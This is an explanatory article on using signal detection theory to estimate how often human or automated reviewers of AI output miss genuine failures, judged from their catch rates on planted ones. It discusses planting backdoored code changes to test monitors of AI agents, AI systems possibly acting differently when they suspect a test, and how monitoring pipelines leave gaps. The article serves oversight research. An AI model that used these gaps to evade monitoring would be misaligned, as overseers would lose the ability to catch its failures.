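# Estimating real miss rates from the detection of planted failures

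## How a reviewer's hits, misses and false alarms are measured

Many organisations have a person or another program review an AI model's output before using it. The output may be code, a medical summary or an action proposed by a software agent. The reviewer flags items that seem to contain a failure and passes the rest. Ordinary records are a poor guide to how many failures get through. When the reviewer flags an item, somebody investigates and learns whether the flag was right. But a failure that the reviewer passes normally goes unnoticed until it does damage, and even then people may not connect the damage with the review.

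Organisations usually get round this problem by planting failures. They mix items known to contain a failure into the reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer flags. Airport security services do this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of real bags. For work done with AI, *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes planting known errors in otherwise verified cases wherever natural errors are too rare to provide a test.

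A planted failure is one that somebody deliberately placed among the reviewed items, while a genuine failure arose in the ordinary course of work. The catch rate on planted failures is easy to compute, but the organisation cares about the catch rate on genuine ones. Explaining when the first rate can substitute for the second requires a few terms from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people distinguish between two kinds of thing when the evidence is uncertain.

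### Four outcomes and two rates

An item either contains a failure or is sound, and the reviewer either flags it or passes it. The table shows the four possible outcomes, with counts from an invented test in which a reviewer sees 100 planted failures and 1,000 verified clean items (items checked closely enough to treat as free of failures).

| | Reviewer flags the item | Reviewer passes the item |
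|---|---|---|
| Item contains a failure | Hit: 80 | Miss: 20 |
| Item is sound | False alarm: 50 | Correct pass: 950 |

The catch rate, which signal detection texts call the hit rate and write as H, is the share of failures that the reviewer flags, here 80 out of 100, or 0.80. The miss rate is 1 − H, or 0.20. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items that the reviewer flags, here 50 out of 1,000, or 0.05. H is calculated only from failures and F only from sound items, so the proportion of planted failures in the test does not affect either calculation, though it may well change how the reviewer behaves.

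H alone is a poor measure of skill, because a reviewer can raise it by flagging more of everything. Flagging every item gives an H of 1.00, and flagging four items in five at random, without reading any of them, matches the 0.80 in the table. Hofer and Schwaninger raise this problem in *Reliable and Valid Measures of Threat Detection Performance in X-ray Screening*, because airport security regulators sometimes prefer to judge screeners on the hit rate alone. An anxious screener can do well on that measure by rejecting most bags, which causes a queue at the checkpoint. In their example, many screeners began to reject bags at the slightest doubt the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hits and false alarms both rose, but the screeners were about as good as before at telling a dangerous bag from a harmless one.

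A planted test needs verified sound items as well as failures. Suppose the organisation instead treats 1,000 unverified items from the ordinary queue as sound, when ten of them contain genuine failures. If the reviewer flags eight of those ten and 5% of the rest, the organisation will record a false-alarm rate of about 5.75% instead of 5%, because it will count the eight correct flags as false alarms. The distortion is small here, but it grows with the share of genuine failures in the queue.

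### The equal-variance Gaussian model

H and F both depend on how well the reviewer tells failures from sound items and on how readily the reviewer flags items. Signal detection theory is the standard model for separating the two, and *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives its formulas.

A reviewer reading an item can be thought of as forming an overall impression of how wrong it looks, which a single number could express. Stanislaw and Todorov call this number the decision variable. In most reviewing it exists only in the reviewer's head, but sometimes others can see it. For example, if a psychologist diagnoses attention deficit hyperactivity disorder whenever a child scores 10 or more on a checklist, the score is the decision variable and 10 is the cutoff.

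The impression varies from item to item because some failures look worse than others and some sound items look odd. Attention also drifts, so the same item might make a different impression on another day. The impressions from many sound items therefore form one distribution, and those from many failures form another, which is higher on the scale if the reviewer has any ability to tell failures from sound items. The equal-variance Gaussian model also assumes that both distributions are normal (bell-shaped) and have the same standard deviation, a measure of spread.

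For convenience, the scale's unit is that standard deviation and its zero is the centre of the sound items. The distance from zero up to the centre of the failures is d′ (pronounced "dee-prime"), the reviewer's discriminability. A d′ of zero means that the reviewer cannot tell failures from sound items. The reviewer flags any item whose impression exceeds a cutoff, called the criterion. H is the part of the failure curve above the cutoff, and F is the part of the sound curve above it.

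Two functions convert between positions on the scale and these proportions. Φ takes a position, in standard deviations from the centre of a normal curve, and gives the share of the area under the curve to the left of that position, so Φ(−1.64) is about 0.05. Its inverse, z, converts a share to a position, so z(0.05) is about −1.64. Common spreadsheets include both.

With them it is possible to work back from the counts to the reviewer. In the example the reviewer flags 5% of sound items, so the cutoff must sit 1.645 standard deviations above the centre of the sound curve. The reviewer flags 80% of failures, so the same cutoff must sit 0.842 standard deviations below the centre of the failure curve. The two centres are therefore 1.645 + 0.842 ≈ 2.49 apart. In general,

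d′ = z(H) − z(F)

and a companion measure gives the place of the cutoff:

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)].

c is measured from the point halfway between the two centres, which is 1.24 in the example. The cutoff is at 1.645, so c is about 0.40. A positive value means the reviewer needs quite a lot of evidence before flagging, a negative value means the reviewer flags readily, and at zero the miss and false-alarm rates are equal. Many papers instead report β, the height of the failure curve at the cutoff divided by the height of the sound curve there, which is about 2.7 in the example. Stanislaw and Todorov note that many authors now prefer c because c, unlike β, does not shift with d′.

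Solving the first formula for H gives the expression that matters most for planted tests:

H = Φ(d′ + z(F)).

A reviewer's catch rate (H) depends on their willingness to flag, called the criterion, as well as their ability to recognise a failure, measured by d′. With d′ fixed at 2.49, a reviewer who flags freely enough to have a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.20 has an H of 0.95. If the same reviewer flags so sparingly that F drops to 0.01, H falls to 0.56. The miss rate therefore rises from 5% to 44% with no change in the reviewer's ability to recognise a failure. A planted test records H at whatever criterion the reviewer used during the test, and experiments on rare targets give reason to doubt that the criterion stays constant.

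Gan and Gan use the same relation to set targets. To catch 90% of errors while flagging no more than 5% of sound items, a reviewer needs a d′ of 1.645 + 1.282, or about 2.93. The reviewer in the example has a lower d′ and could catch 90% only by accepting more false alarms.

Separating ability from readiness to flag has settled some practical disputes. In 1949 the radiologist L. H. Garland told his colleagues that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the profession found this disturbing and mysterious until researchers discovered that different response biases were partly to blame. Radiologists then received instructions to go through all the images with a low criterion and recheck the positive ones with a high criterion. Factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their criterion rises.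 Someone who saw only the falling catch rate might blame fading ability and choose the wrong remedy.

In a small test, a reviewer may catch every planted failure. H is then 1, z(H) is infinite and d′ has no usable value. A false-alarm rate of zero causes the same problem. One common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of failures and to the number of sound items, before computing the rates. A reviewer who catches 20 out of 20 then gets an H of 20.5/21, or 0.976, and a finite z of 1.98. Stanislaw and Todorov report that advocates of this correction apply it to all data, even when neither rate is 0 or 1. In the running example it changes d′ only from 2.49 to 2.47. Even with the correction, a d′ based on 20 failures is a rough figure.

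Psychologists have long used these measures outside the laboratory, in areas such as lie detection, jury decisions and industrial inspection, and several recent authors apply them to the monitoring of AI. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, take a signal detection view of how people notice inaccurate and unfair outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments in which participants checked information that an AI system had extracted. How well they found the errors depended on what they saw before the task and how the experimenters laid out the information during it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, list error detection as one of three ways human oversight can reduce harm, and say that it depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the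 available interventions work. The dependence on detectability is a problem for planted tests, because whoever builds the test chooses which errors go into it.

### Failures missed and failures among the passed items

The miss rate is easy to confuse with the share of passed items that contain failures, which can be much lower. Suppose the reviewer from the example checks 10,000 ordinary items with a base rate of 1%, so that 100 contain a real failure, and assume for now that H and F are the same as in the test. The reviewer catches 80 failures and misses 20, a miss rate of 20%. Of the 9,900 sound items, the reviewer flags 495 and passes 9,405. The reviewer therefore passes 9,425 items in total, of which 20, or about 0.2%, contain failures.

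So the reviewer misses 20% of failures, and 0.2% of what the reviewer passes is faulty. The two figures differ by a factor of nearly a hundred because the miss rate divides the 20 misses by the 100 failures, while the other figure divides the same 20 by everything that went through. Writing b for the base rate, the share of failures among passed items is

b(1 − H) / [b(1 − H) + (1 − b)(1 − F)].

When failures are rare, this expression depends mostly on the base rate. If the reviewer passed all 10,000 items, only 1% of the passed items would be faulty, which may seem acceptable, but the miss rate would be 100%. Raising the base rate from 1% to 10% would increase the share of failures among passed items to about 2.3%, even if the reviewer did nothing differently.

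Somebody about to rely on one passed item needs to know the chance that it is faulty, which is 0.2%, while somebody deciding how much protection the review adds needs the miss rate. An organisation that rechecks a random sample of passed items and finds two failures in a thousand has measured only the share of failures among passed items. To work out the miss rate, it also needs to know how many genuine failures the reviewer caught.

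Of the 575 items the reviewer flags, only 80 are failures. About six flags in seven are therefore false alarms, even though the reviewer wrongly flags only one sound item in twenty. People who work through the flagged items may come to think the reviewer is careless.

### Two meanings of "sensitivity"

The word "sensitivity" has two meanings in the literature. In medicine, a test's sensitivity is the share of ill patients it identifies, which is H, and its specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, which is 1 − F. In psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception, sensitivity is the ability to tell signal from noise, regardless of how readily the observer responds, and is usually measured by d′. The reviewer in the example has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% in the medical sense, and a sensitivity of 2.49 in the psychophysical sense. If the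 reviewer starts to flag more freely, sensitivity in the medical sense rises, but under the model d′ stays the same. Calling d′ "discriminability" and H "catch rate" avoids the confusion.

### Where the equal-variance model fails

The measure d′ is useful because it stays the same when the criterion moves, but this holds only if both assumptions of the model hold. If the two distributions are not normal, or if one is wider than the other, d′ will change as the reviewer becomes more or less willing to flag, even though the distributions overlap as much as before. Stanislaw and Todorov call the assumption of equal spread "particularly suspect". A single planted test cannot check it, because one value of H and one of F will fit an equal-variance model whether or not the spreads are equal.

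To check the assumptions, a tester needs several pairs of H and F from the same reviewer. The easiest way to get them is to ask for a confidence rating with each decision. On a six-step scale from "certainly sound" to "certainly a failure", the tester can place the cutoff between any two neighbouring steps, which gives five pairs. Plotting H against F traces out the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. If the tester plots z(H) against z(F) instead, normal distributions give a straight line. Its slope equals the standard deviation of the sound items divided by that of the failures, so it is 1 when the spreads are equal.

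Hofer and Schwaninger tested the Gaussian model in 2004 with data from 62 airport screeners, who judged X-ray images of bags, half of which contained bombs, before and after computer-based training. The model did not fit. Two straight lines described the ROC curves better than the smooth curve the model requires, and the plots of z(H) against z(F) were bent, more clearly after training. This pattern would be expected if a screener either detected something or did not, with no gradations of evidence in between. The curves were drawn from the screeners' pooled answers, but tests on individuals also showed significant departures from the model for several of them. The two researchers recommended reporting A′ alongside d′. A′ estimates the area under the ROC curve from a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates, and researchers often describe it as free of assumptions.

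Later evidence counts against that recommendation. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) asked professional screeners to inspect some images as they would at work, and for others to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. For prohibited items that the screeners knew from training, the stricter instruction raised H from 0.79 to 0.90 and F from 0.09 to 0.25. It also lowered d′ from 2.25 to 2.01, and from 1.63 to 1.27 for unfamiliar items, although a good measure of discriminability should have stayed level. A′ fell too, because its formula implies a symmetrical ROC curve of its own. The analysis covered only 21 of the 31 screeners, as it left out ten who hardly changed their behaviour under the stricter instruction. But eye-tracking showed that the screeners looked at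 the prohibited items about equally often under both instructions, which suggests that the stricter instruction changed how they decided rather than how they searched.

A second experiment by Sterchi and colleagues used confidence ratings from 122 screeners and found an average slope of 0.54. The pooled plots of z(H) against z(F) were roughly straight, so the shape that Hofer and Schwaninger found may not be general. Both studies nevertheless suggest that the spreads are unequal. A slope near 0.5 means that the impressions made by failures are about twice as spread out as those made by sound items. Sterchi and colleagues plausibly attribute this to large differences in how easy prohibited items are to recognise. Errors in AI outputs surely differ at least as much, from an invented citation that anyone would notice to a wrong sign in the middle of a long calculation, but the slope for these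 errors cannot be estimated from airport data.

For unequal spread there is a modified index,

d_a = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s·z(F)],

where s is the slope. With s = 1 it reduces to d′. Sterchi and colleagues advise researchers who lack ROC data to calculate it with slopes of 0.5 and 1 and to treat the results as limits. They do not regard 0.5 as a constant of nature. Some X-ray studies fit a slope of 1, one even points to a slope above 1, and for a reviewer with very low discriminability a slope of 0.5 would imply performance worse than guessing over part of the curve. Gan and Gan likewise advise replacing d′ with an unequal-variance index when the slope differs from 1.

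The choice of slope directly affects the predicted miss rate. For the reviewer in the example, with H = 0.80 at F = 0.05, the table shows the catch rate predicted by each slope if the reviewer starts flagging less or more often.

| False-alarm rate | Catch rate if the slope is 1 | Catch rate if the slope is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The columns agree at the test's own false-alarm rate because the 80 catches out of 100 are a count that needs no model. They differ once someone applies the result to a different false-alarm rate. For a reviewer who flags only 1% of sound items in daily work, the same test leads the equal-variance model to predict a miss rate of 44% and the model with a slope of 0.5 to predict 31%.

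## When the catch rate on planted failures equals the catch rate on genuine ones

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose that leading AI companies plant deliberate flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, among the work of their own AI agents. The companies would then report what share got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues treat that share as a proxy for how often real problems get through, but add in a note that such tests "plausibly overstate real-world detection", because people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test.

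The error in a miss rate estimated from planted failures depends on which failures were planted and how the reviewer treated them. A little algebra separates these two effects.

### Splitting the gap into two parts

Suppose somebody sorts all failures into classes, which may be levels of difficulty, kinds of error or combinations of both, and x stands for any one class. Let q(x) be the share of planted failures that belong to class x, and p(x) the share of genuine failures that do. Let h_P(x) be the reviewer's chance of catching a planted failure of that class, and h_R(x) the chance of catching a genuine one. The two overall catch rates are then weighted averages:

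H_P = Σ q(x)h_P(x)

H_R = Σ p(x)h_R(x).

Now take a third, hypothetical rate, Σ p(x)h_P(x). This is what the reviewer would score on failures that came in the genuine proportions, if the reviewer caught each class as often as in the test. Subtracting this rate from H_P and adding it back gives

H_P − H_R = Σ [q(x) − p(x)]h_P(x) + Σ p(x)[h_P(x) − h_R(x)].

The first sum is the difference in difficulty mix. It is positive when the test contains too many failures from classes the reviewer finds easy. The second sum is the difference in reviewer behaviour, or how much more often the reviewer catches a planted failure than a genuine one of the same class. It also includes the effect of any differences between planted and genuine failures that the classes do not capture.

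The equation is an identity, so it holds for any reviewer, human or automated, however they decide. Social scientists call it the Kitagawa–Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition and use it to study wage gaps, among other things. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same two terms to explain why a predictive model performs worse in one hospital than in another.

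The split depends on the choice of hypothetical rate. Using Σ q(x)h_R(x) gives a mix term weighted by h_R and a behaviour term weighted by q. The total is the same, but the parts can differ in size and sign. Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues (2026), in *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?*, show this with intensive-care patients who had a raised heart rate. The death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher among men than among women. With women as the reference group, the patients' condition on admission added 2.1 points to that gap. With men as the reference group, it subtracted 0.7 points, although that figure was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They advise analysts to report both versions.

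The version derived above is a more practical starting point for planted tests because its mix term uses h_P, which the test measures, rather than h_R, which the organisation does not know. If the organisation learned p(x) from another source, it could calculate the mix term and correct for it by reweighting, leaving only the behaviour term unknown.

### The same reviewer on easier and harder failures

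The mix alone can produce a large gap. In the following example, the reviewer treats planted and genuine failures identically, so the behaviour term is zero.

| Difficulty | Catch rate | Share of planted failures | Share of genuine failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 50% | 20% |
| Moderate | 0.70 | 40% | 30% |
| Hard | 0.20 | 10% | 50% |

The reviewer catches 0.475 + 0.28 + 0.02 = 77.5% of the planted failures and 0.19 + 0.21 + 0.10 = 50% of the genuine ones. The miss rate is therefore 22.5% in the test and 50% in real work.

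The error carries over into anything calculated from the test. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter on software testing, describes a long-standing method of estimating how many genuine faults remain by assuming that testers find them at the same rate as planted ones. Suppose that 200 genuine failures pass through the queue in the example and the reviewer catches 100. The organisation knows only about those 100, so it divides by 0.775, estimates that there were 129 in all and concludes that about 29 got through, when 100 actually did. The chapter describes the assumptions behind such estimates as "troubling" but still preferable to a guess.

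In signal detection terms, each class of failure has its own d′. If the reviewer's false-alarm rate is 0.05, the three catch rates correspond to a d′ of 3.29 for easy failures, 2.17 for moderate ones and 0.80 for hard ones, all with the same criterion. Someone who ignored the classes would calculate a d′ of 2.40 from the planted failures and 1.64 from the genuine ones, and might wrongly conclude that the reviewer is less careful when not being tested.

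The false-alarm rate gives no warning of any of this. Take the earlier reviewer with a d′ of 2.49, who catches 80% of planted failures while flagging 5% of sound items. If genuine failures are harder to tell from sound work, so that d′ for them is only 1.5, the catch rate is

H = Φ(1.5 − 1.645) ≈ 0.44.

The reviewer still flags 5% of sound items, because that rate depends only on the sound items and the cutoff. A manager who saw the same false-alarm rate in the test and in daily work might take it as a sign that the test was realistic, even though the reviewer was missing 56% of genuine failures instead of 20%.

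The catch rate on planted failures can depend a lot on which failures are planted. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) reports how often AI systems that review scientific papers found errors injected into astrophysics and machine learning papers. In the astrophysics papers, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer found about 9% of the citation errors, between 50% and 53% of the errors in each of the other three categories, and 40.7% of the errors overall. With the same category rates, the overall figure would be about 30% if citation errors made up half of the set and the other categories shared the rest equally, and about 51% if there were no citation errors. Test designers also choose how severe the planted errors are, and almost every system caught more errors, on average, as severity went from subtle to blatant.

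Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, describes making that choice. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, but his first attempt failed because the errors were so basic that general-purpose AI models caught them too easily. After he revised the errors several times, the best of the eleven system configurations he tested caught 71 and the worst caught 30. He drew the errors evenly from 62 categories but notes that nobody knows how common each category is in real papers, so we cannot read the 71% as the share of real errors that the best system would find.

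Planted failures can be harder or easier to detect than real ones. Andrews reported in 2005 that software faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real faults. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) found that automated checks on database answers detected planted errors more easily than real ones.

### What has to hold for the two rates to agree

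H_P and H_R are equal if q(x) = p(x) and h_P(x) = h_R(x) for every class x. They are still equal if q(x) and p(x) differ only in how they divide failures among classes that the reviewer catches equally often. The base rate does not appear in the identity, so it matters only if it changes how the reviewer behaves.

In practice, these two equalities depend on five conditions: planted and genuine failures have the same mix within each known class, the reviewer cannot recognise the plants, the same criterion applies to both, every class of genuine failure has a plant, and the labels are correct.

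Matching the mix requires classes that group failures of similar difficulty, and the type of error is a weak guide to difficulty. *An experimental evaluation of error seeding as a program validation technique* reports an experiment on 17 programs that different people had written to do the same job. The experimenters planted one error at a time to make 408 faulty versions, then measured difficulty by the average time before a version failed. Both planted and original errors ranged widely in difficulty, which gave some support to the idea that the two groups are roughly comparable. But errors of a single type also varied in difficulty, so a test that copies the genuine proportions of wrong units, missing citations and so on may still be too easy or too hard within each type.

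A reviewer who can recognise planted errors may flag them without noticing what is wrong. A planted error might differ slightly in writing style from the text around it, or always arrive on a Monday. If the reviewer recognises a share r of the plants and catches the others at the usual rate H, the measured catch rate is r + (1 − r)H. With r at 0.3 and H at 0.80, that is 86%. The false alarm rate does not change, because the reviewer is no more suspicious of sound items than before. General alertness during a known test period is easier to detect, because a reviewer who is readier to flag everything will also flag more sound items.

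The criterion therefore has to match too, and it helps to compare false-alarm rates in the test and in ordinary work. For instance, the reviewer with a d′ of 2.49 caught 95% of failures at one criterion and 56% at a stricter one.

A reviewer's effort can change along with the criterion, and more effort raises d′. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that checked figures in a draft by looking them up one at a time. It caught about a third of the planted defects when allowed one lookup and all of them when allowed nine. When the experimenter told it the true error rate, it checked more as that rate rose. Such a reviewer could therefore check more during a test that makes failures seem common than during ordinary work, and the measured catch rate would then be too high even if the plants were perfect copies of genuine failures.

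The planted failures must also cover every class that occurs among genuine failures. Gan and Gan make the narrower point that planted cases measure detection only of the planted classes, so an organisation should plant the classes of error that its requirement names. A hospital that needs to know whether its reviewers notice invented drug interactions will not find out by testing them with wrong dosages.

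The labels also have to be right, because some plants turn out not to be failures. In software testing, a small planted change may alter a program's text without changing its behavior, which makes the altered program an "equivalent mutant". *Fault-Based Testing* gives an example in which a set of tests exposes one of four altered programs, for a score of 25%. One of the four is equivalent to the original, so the correct score is one of three, or about 33%. Counting harmless plants as failures would also lower a human reviewer's score. If ten of 100 plants are harmless and the reviewer flags 80% of the real failures and 5% of the harmless items, the measured catch rate is 72.5% instead of 80%.

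Labels on genuine failures can be just as uncertain. Venkat and Anjali used a language model to grade the answers of a system that queries databases. When they rebuilt the grader and reran it on the same answers, 114 changed from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong, raising the system's apparent accuracy from 72.9% to 82.6%. Any catch rate on the wrong answers would therefore depend on which grader had labeled them wrong.

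### When the two rates agree by accident

Because the two terms can have opposite signs, a planted rate can equal the genuine rate when none of the important conditions hold. Keep the genuine failures from the table, which the reviewer catches 50% of the time, and suppose that a conscientious tester makes the plants harder: 10% easy, 20% moderate and 70% hard. Suppose also that the reviewer half suspects a test and looks more carefully, so that the catch rates on plants are 0.95 for easy ones, 0.80 for moderate ones and 0.35 for hard ones. The planted catch rate is then

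0.10 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.35 = 0.50.

The mix term is −10.5 percentage points and the behaviour term is +10.5, so they cancel. If the organisation later audited its genuine failures thoroughly and found that the reviewer had caught half of them, it might declare the test valid.

The agreement would not last. If the tester disguised the plants better, so that the reviewer treated them like any other item, the planted catch rate would drop to 37.5%, making the estimate worse even though the test had improved. If instead the genuine failures became easier to catch, with a mix of 50/40/10, their catch rate would rise to 77.5% while the planted rate stayed at 50%. Even while the overall rates matched, the test would overstate the catch rate on hard failures, at 35% instead of 20%, and those may do the most damage. A match between overall rates is therefore weak evidence that a test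 is accurate. A match within each class is much stronger evidence, but it takes far more genuine failures to establish.

### Failures of a kind that nobody planted

h_P(x) has no measured value for a class that the tester never planted, so the decomposition cannot be completed. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) addresses the same problem in machine learning. It compares a model's performance in two settings only on the kinds of case that occur in both, and adds a separate term for cases that were rare or absent in the first.

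It is still possible to put limits on the overall rate. Let u be the share of genuine failures that belong to unplanted classes, and let H now be the reviewer's catch rate on all the other genuine failures. If the reviewer catches unplanted classes at some unknown rate h, the overall rate is

(1 − u)H + uh.

Since h lies between 0 and 1, the overall rate lies between (1 − u)H and (1 − u)H + u. If H is 0.80, the overall rate is between 0.72 and 0.82 when u is 10%, and between 0.56 and 0.86 when u is 30%.

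The range is always u wide. Planting more failures in the classes already covered makes H more precise but doesn't narrow the range. When H is high, the range extends further below H than above it. If H is 0.80 and u is 10%, the true rate may be up to eight points below H but at most two points above it. Both limits assume that H is right for the classes it covers, so any error in mix or behaviour adds to the uncertainty.

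The lower limit rises slightly if we assume that a reviewer flags unfamiliar failures at least as often as sound items, which makes h no smaller than F. With F at 0.05 and u at 10%, the limit moves from 0.72 to 0.725. The assumption is usually reasonable, but a failure can look more convincing than sound work, for example when an AI model has polished a wrong answer until it reads better than a correct one.

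The harder problem is that u is unknown, and a tester is most likely to leave out the classes that nobody has thought of. Every system Litvak tried missed the same seven of his 100 planted errors, and all seven were deletions from papers. From one paper he removed the preregistration details and the authors' statement that they had reported all their measures, and no system flagged either omission. If he had planted only altered text, his results would not have revealed this weakness. He also considered estimating how common each category of error really is by dividing the number found by the catch rate, but this is impossible when the catch rate is zero.

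Where a failure occurs can matter as much as what kind it is. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. If a tester puts planted failures directly into the human reviewers' queue, the measured catch rate applies only to failures that reach that queue. People catch none of the others, so the share of failures they catch is exactly (1 − u)H, the lower limit. Since so few transcripts reach a person, u could be very large. This is a good reason to scatter the planted failures across all of the agents' activity, as Pistillo and colleagues propose, and to count a miss only when a failure escapes every stage.

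### Plants in outputs that nobody has checked

The easiest way to make a planted failure is to damage an ordinary AI output. But the output may already contain a genuine failure that nobody has noticed, in which case it has two failures and the tester knows of only one.

Hosts may often contain failures of their own. *To Err Is Human* (2025) injected 90 mistakes into 15 papers to measure how many an AI checker would find. The same checker flagged 316 potential mistakes in 60 published papers, more than five per paper. The 60 came from papers with at least one flag, and some of the flags were false, so the figure does not give the error rate of a typical paper. It does suggest that planting failures in an unchecked paper is risky.

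When an item contains both a planted failure and a genuine one, scoring errors can make the recorded catch rate on plants too high or too low. It is too high if the tester counts a hit whenever the reviewer flags the item, because a reviewer who notices the genuine failure and overlooks the plant gets credit for the plant. If H is the chance that the reviewer catches the plant, g is the chance that the reviewer flags the item for some other reason, and the two events are independent, the recorded catch rate is H + (1 − H)g. With H at 0.50 and g at 0.30, it is 65%.

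Sound hosts can cause the same inflation if the reviewer is prone to false alarms. Venkat and Anjali planted errors only in answers that their grader had marked correct, and also scored an unaltered copy of each answer. In one group of 60, they changed how the query summarised the data, and the system withheld 75% of the altered answers. But it also withheld 38% of the same answers when they were unaltered. Of the 37 answers it did not withhold unaltered, it withheld 26, or 70%, because of the planted error. This check is easy with an automated reviewer. A person would probably remember the first copy, so a second person would have to review the other one.

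If the tester instead counts a hit only when the reviewer describes the plant itself, a reviewer who reports the genuine failure and stops there is scored as missing the plant, and perhaps as raising a false alarm too. This would happen often in an organisation that sends an output back as soon as a reviewer finds one serious fault. Litvak matched each system's comments against his list of planted errors. The system that caught 71 of them made 512 comments in all, but because he had not assessed the papers' existing faults, it is unknown how many of its other comments were correct.

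Two failures can also interfere with each other. In the experiment with 408 faulty programs, a planted error occasionally corrected an existing one. *Fault-Based Testing* describes a genuine fault that hid a planted one. The planted fault was a deleted line of code in a small program that converts the line endings in a text file. A file with two kinds of line ending should have exposed the deletion, but the original program already failed on such files in the same way, so the two versions gave identical results. One of the authors used the program regularly and had believed it to be correct.

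Gan and Gan's rule of planting errors only in otherwise verified cases avoids most of this confusion, and asking reviewers to mark where the failure is removes more of it. However, verified outputs are cleaner than those in the ordinary queue. A genuine failure may well come with other oddities that put the reviewer on guard. A planted failure in verified work lacks those clues, which could make it harder to notice, but it could also be easier to notice because it stands out.

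## Experiments on rarity and the reviewer's criterion

A program that flags every output scoring above a fixed cutoff catches the same share of failures whether they make up half of the queue or one item in a thousand. People usually need more evidence before they flag a failure when failures are rare, and they may also stop looking sooner. A reviewer can therefore catch most failures in a test where they are common and a much smaller share in ordinary work, where they are rare.

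### The best cutoff for a given base rate

Some of this adjustment is reasonable, and signal detection theory gives its ideal size. Let p be the base rate, and suppose that an item makes an impression x on the reviewer. Before reading the item, the reviewer should put the odds that it contains a failure at p/(1 − p). The impression multiplies those odds by the height of the failure curve at x, f₁(x), divided by the height of the sound curve there, f₀(x). Bayes' rule therefore gives

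odds of a failure = [p/(1 − p)] × [f₁(x)/f₀(x)].

If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the reviewer does best by flagging whenever these odds exceed 1, which happens when f₁(x)/f₀(x) is greater than (1 − p)/p. Since β is the ratio of the two heights at the cutoff, the ideal cutoff satisfies

ln β = ln[(1 − p)/p].

In the equal-variance model ln β equals d′ × c, so the ideal criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

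and the catch rate is Φ(d′/2 − c). For the reviewer with a d′ of 2.49, the results are as follows.

| Base rate | Ideal c | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 89% | 11% |
| 10% | 0.88 | 64% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 1.85 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 2.77 | 6% | 0.003% |

At a base rate of 1%, the cutoff that minimizes total errors gives a catch rate of only 27%. In 10,000 items, this reviewer would make about 73 misses and 10 false alarms. With the cutoff that is ideal at a base rate of 50%, the reviewer would make only 11 misses but about 1,055 false alarms.

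An organisation would prefer the second result if a miss did it more than about 17 times as much harm as a false alarm. Unequal harms multiply the ideal β by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the ideal c at a 1% base rate returns to zero and the catch rate to 89%. If this ratio stays the same across base rates, it moves the ideal c by the same amount at each. The ideal shift between base rates of 50% and 1% is then (ln 99)/d′, or 1.85 for this reviewer, whatever the ratio is. Researchers can therefore compare real people's shifts with the ideal without knowing how much those people mind each kind of error.

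### Rare targets in the laboratory

*Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) drew attention to the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Participants looked for a tool in grey pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

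Many laboratories have since repeated the finding. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a base rate of 1–30% and one of 40–60%. The criterion was much higher when targets were rare, by 1.80 (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14) on a scale whose unit is the spread of the scores. Discriminability differed by only 0.13, and its interval included zero. Radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable difference from novices.

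The size of the average effect is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may mean that some small studies with weak results were never published, though Caruso and colleagues think differences between the tasks are a more likely cause. They also left out more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria, because the original papers did not give enough data. Since their scale depends on how much participants differ from each other, the 1.80 does not convert directly into a change in c or the catch rate.

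Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, moved the base rate gradually between 100% and 0%. As targets became rarer, people raised their criterion and took less time to declare that a picture contained no target. Their d′ did not vary with the base rate, nor did the time they took to report a target that was there. Wolfe and Van Wert concluded that rarity affects two decisions: whether the object under inspection is a target, which depends on the criterion, and when to give up the search, which depends on what they call a quitting threshold.

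The second decision matters for anyone who reviews long outputs, because a reviewer who stops halfway through a report cannot flag a wrong figure on the last page, however low their criterion. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier eye-tracking study in which most misses of rare targets occurred when people quit before they had looked at the target. Early quitting may hardly change the false-alarm rate, so an organisation that compares a test with ordinary work should also compare how long reviewers spend on the items they pass.

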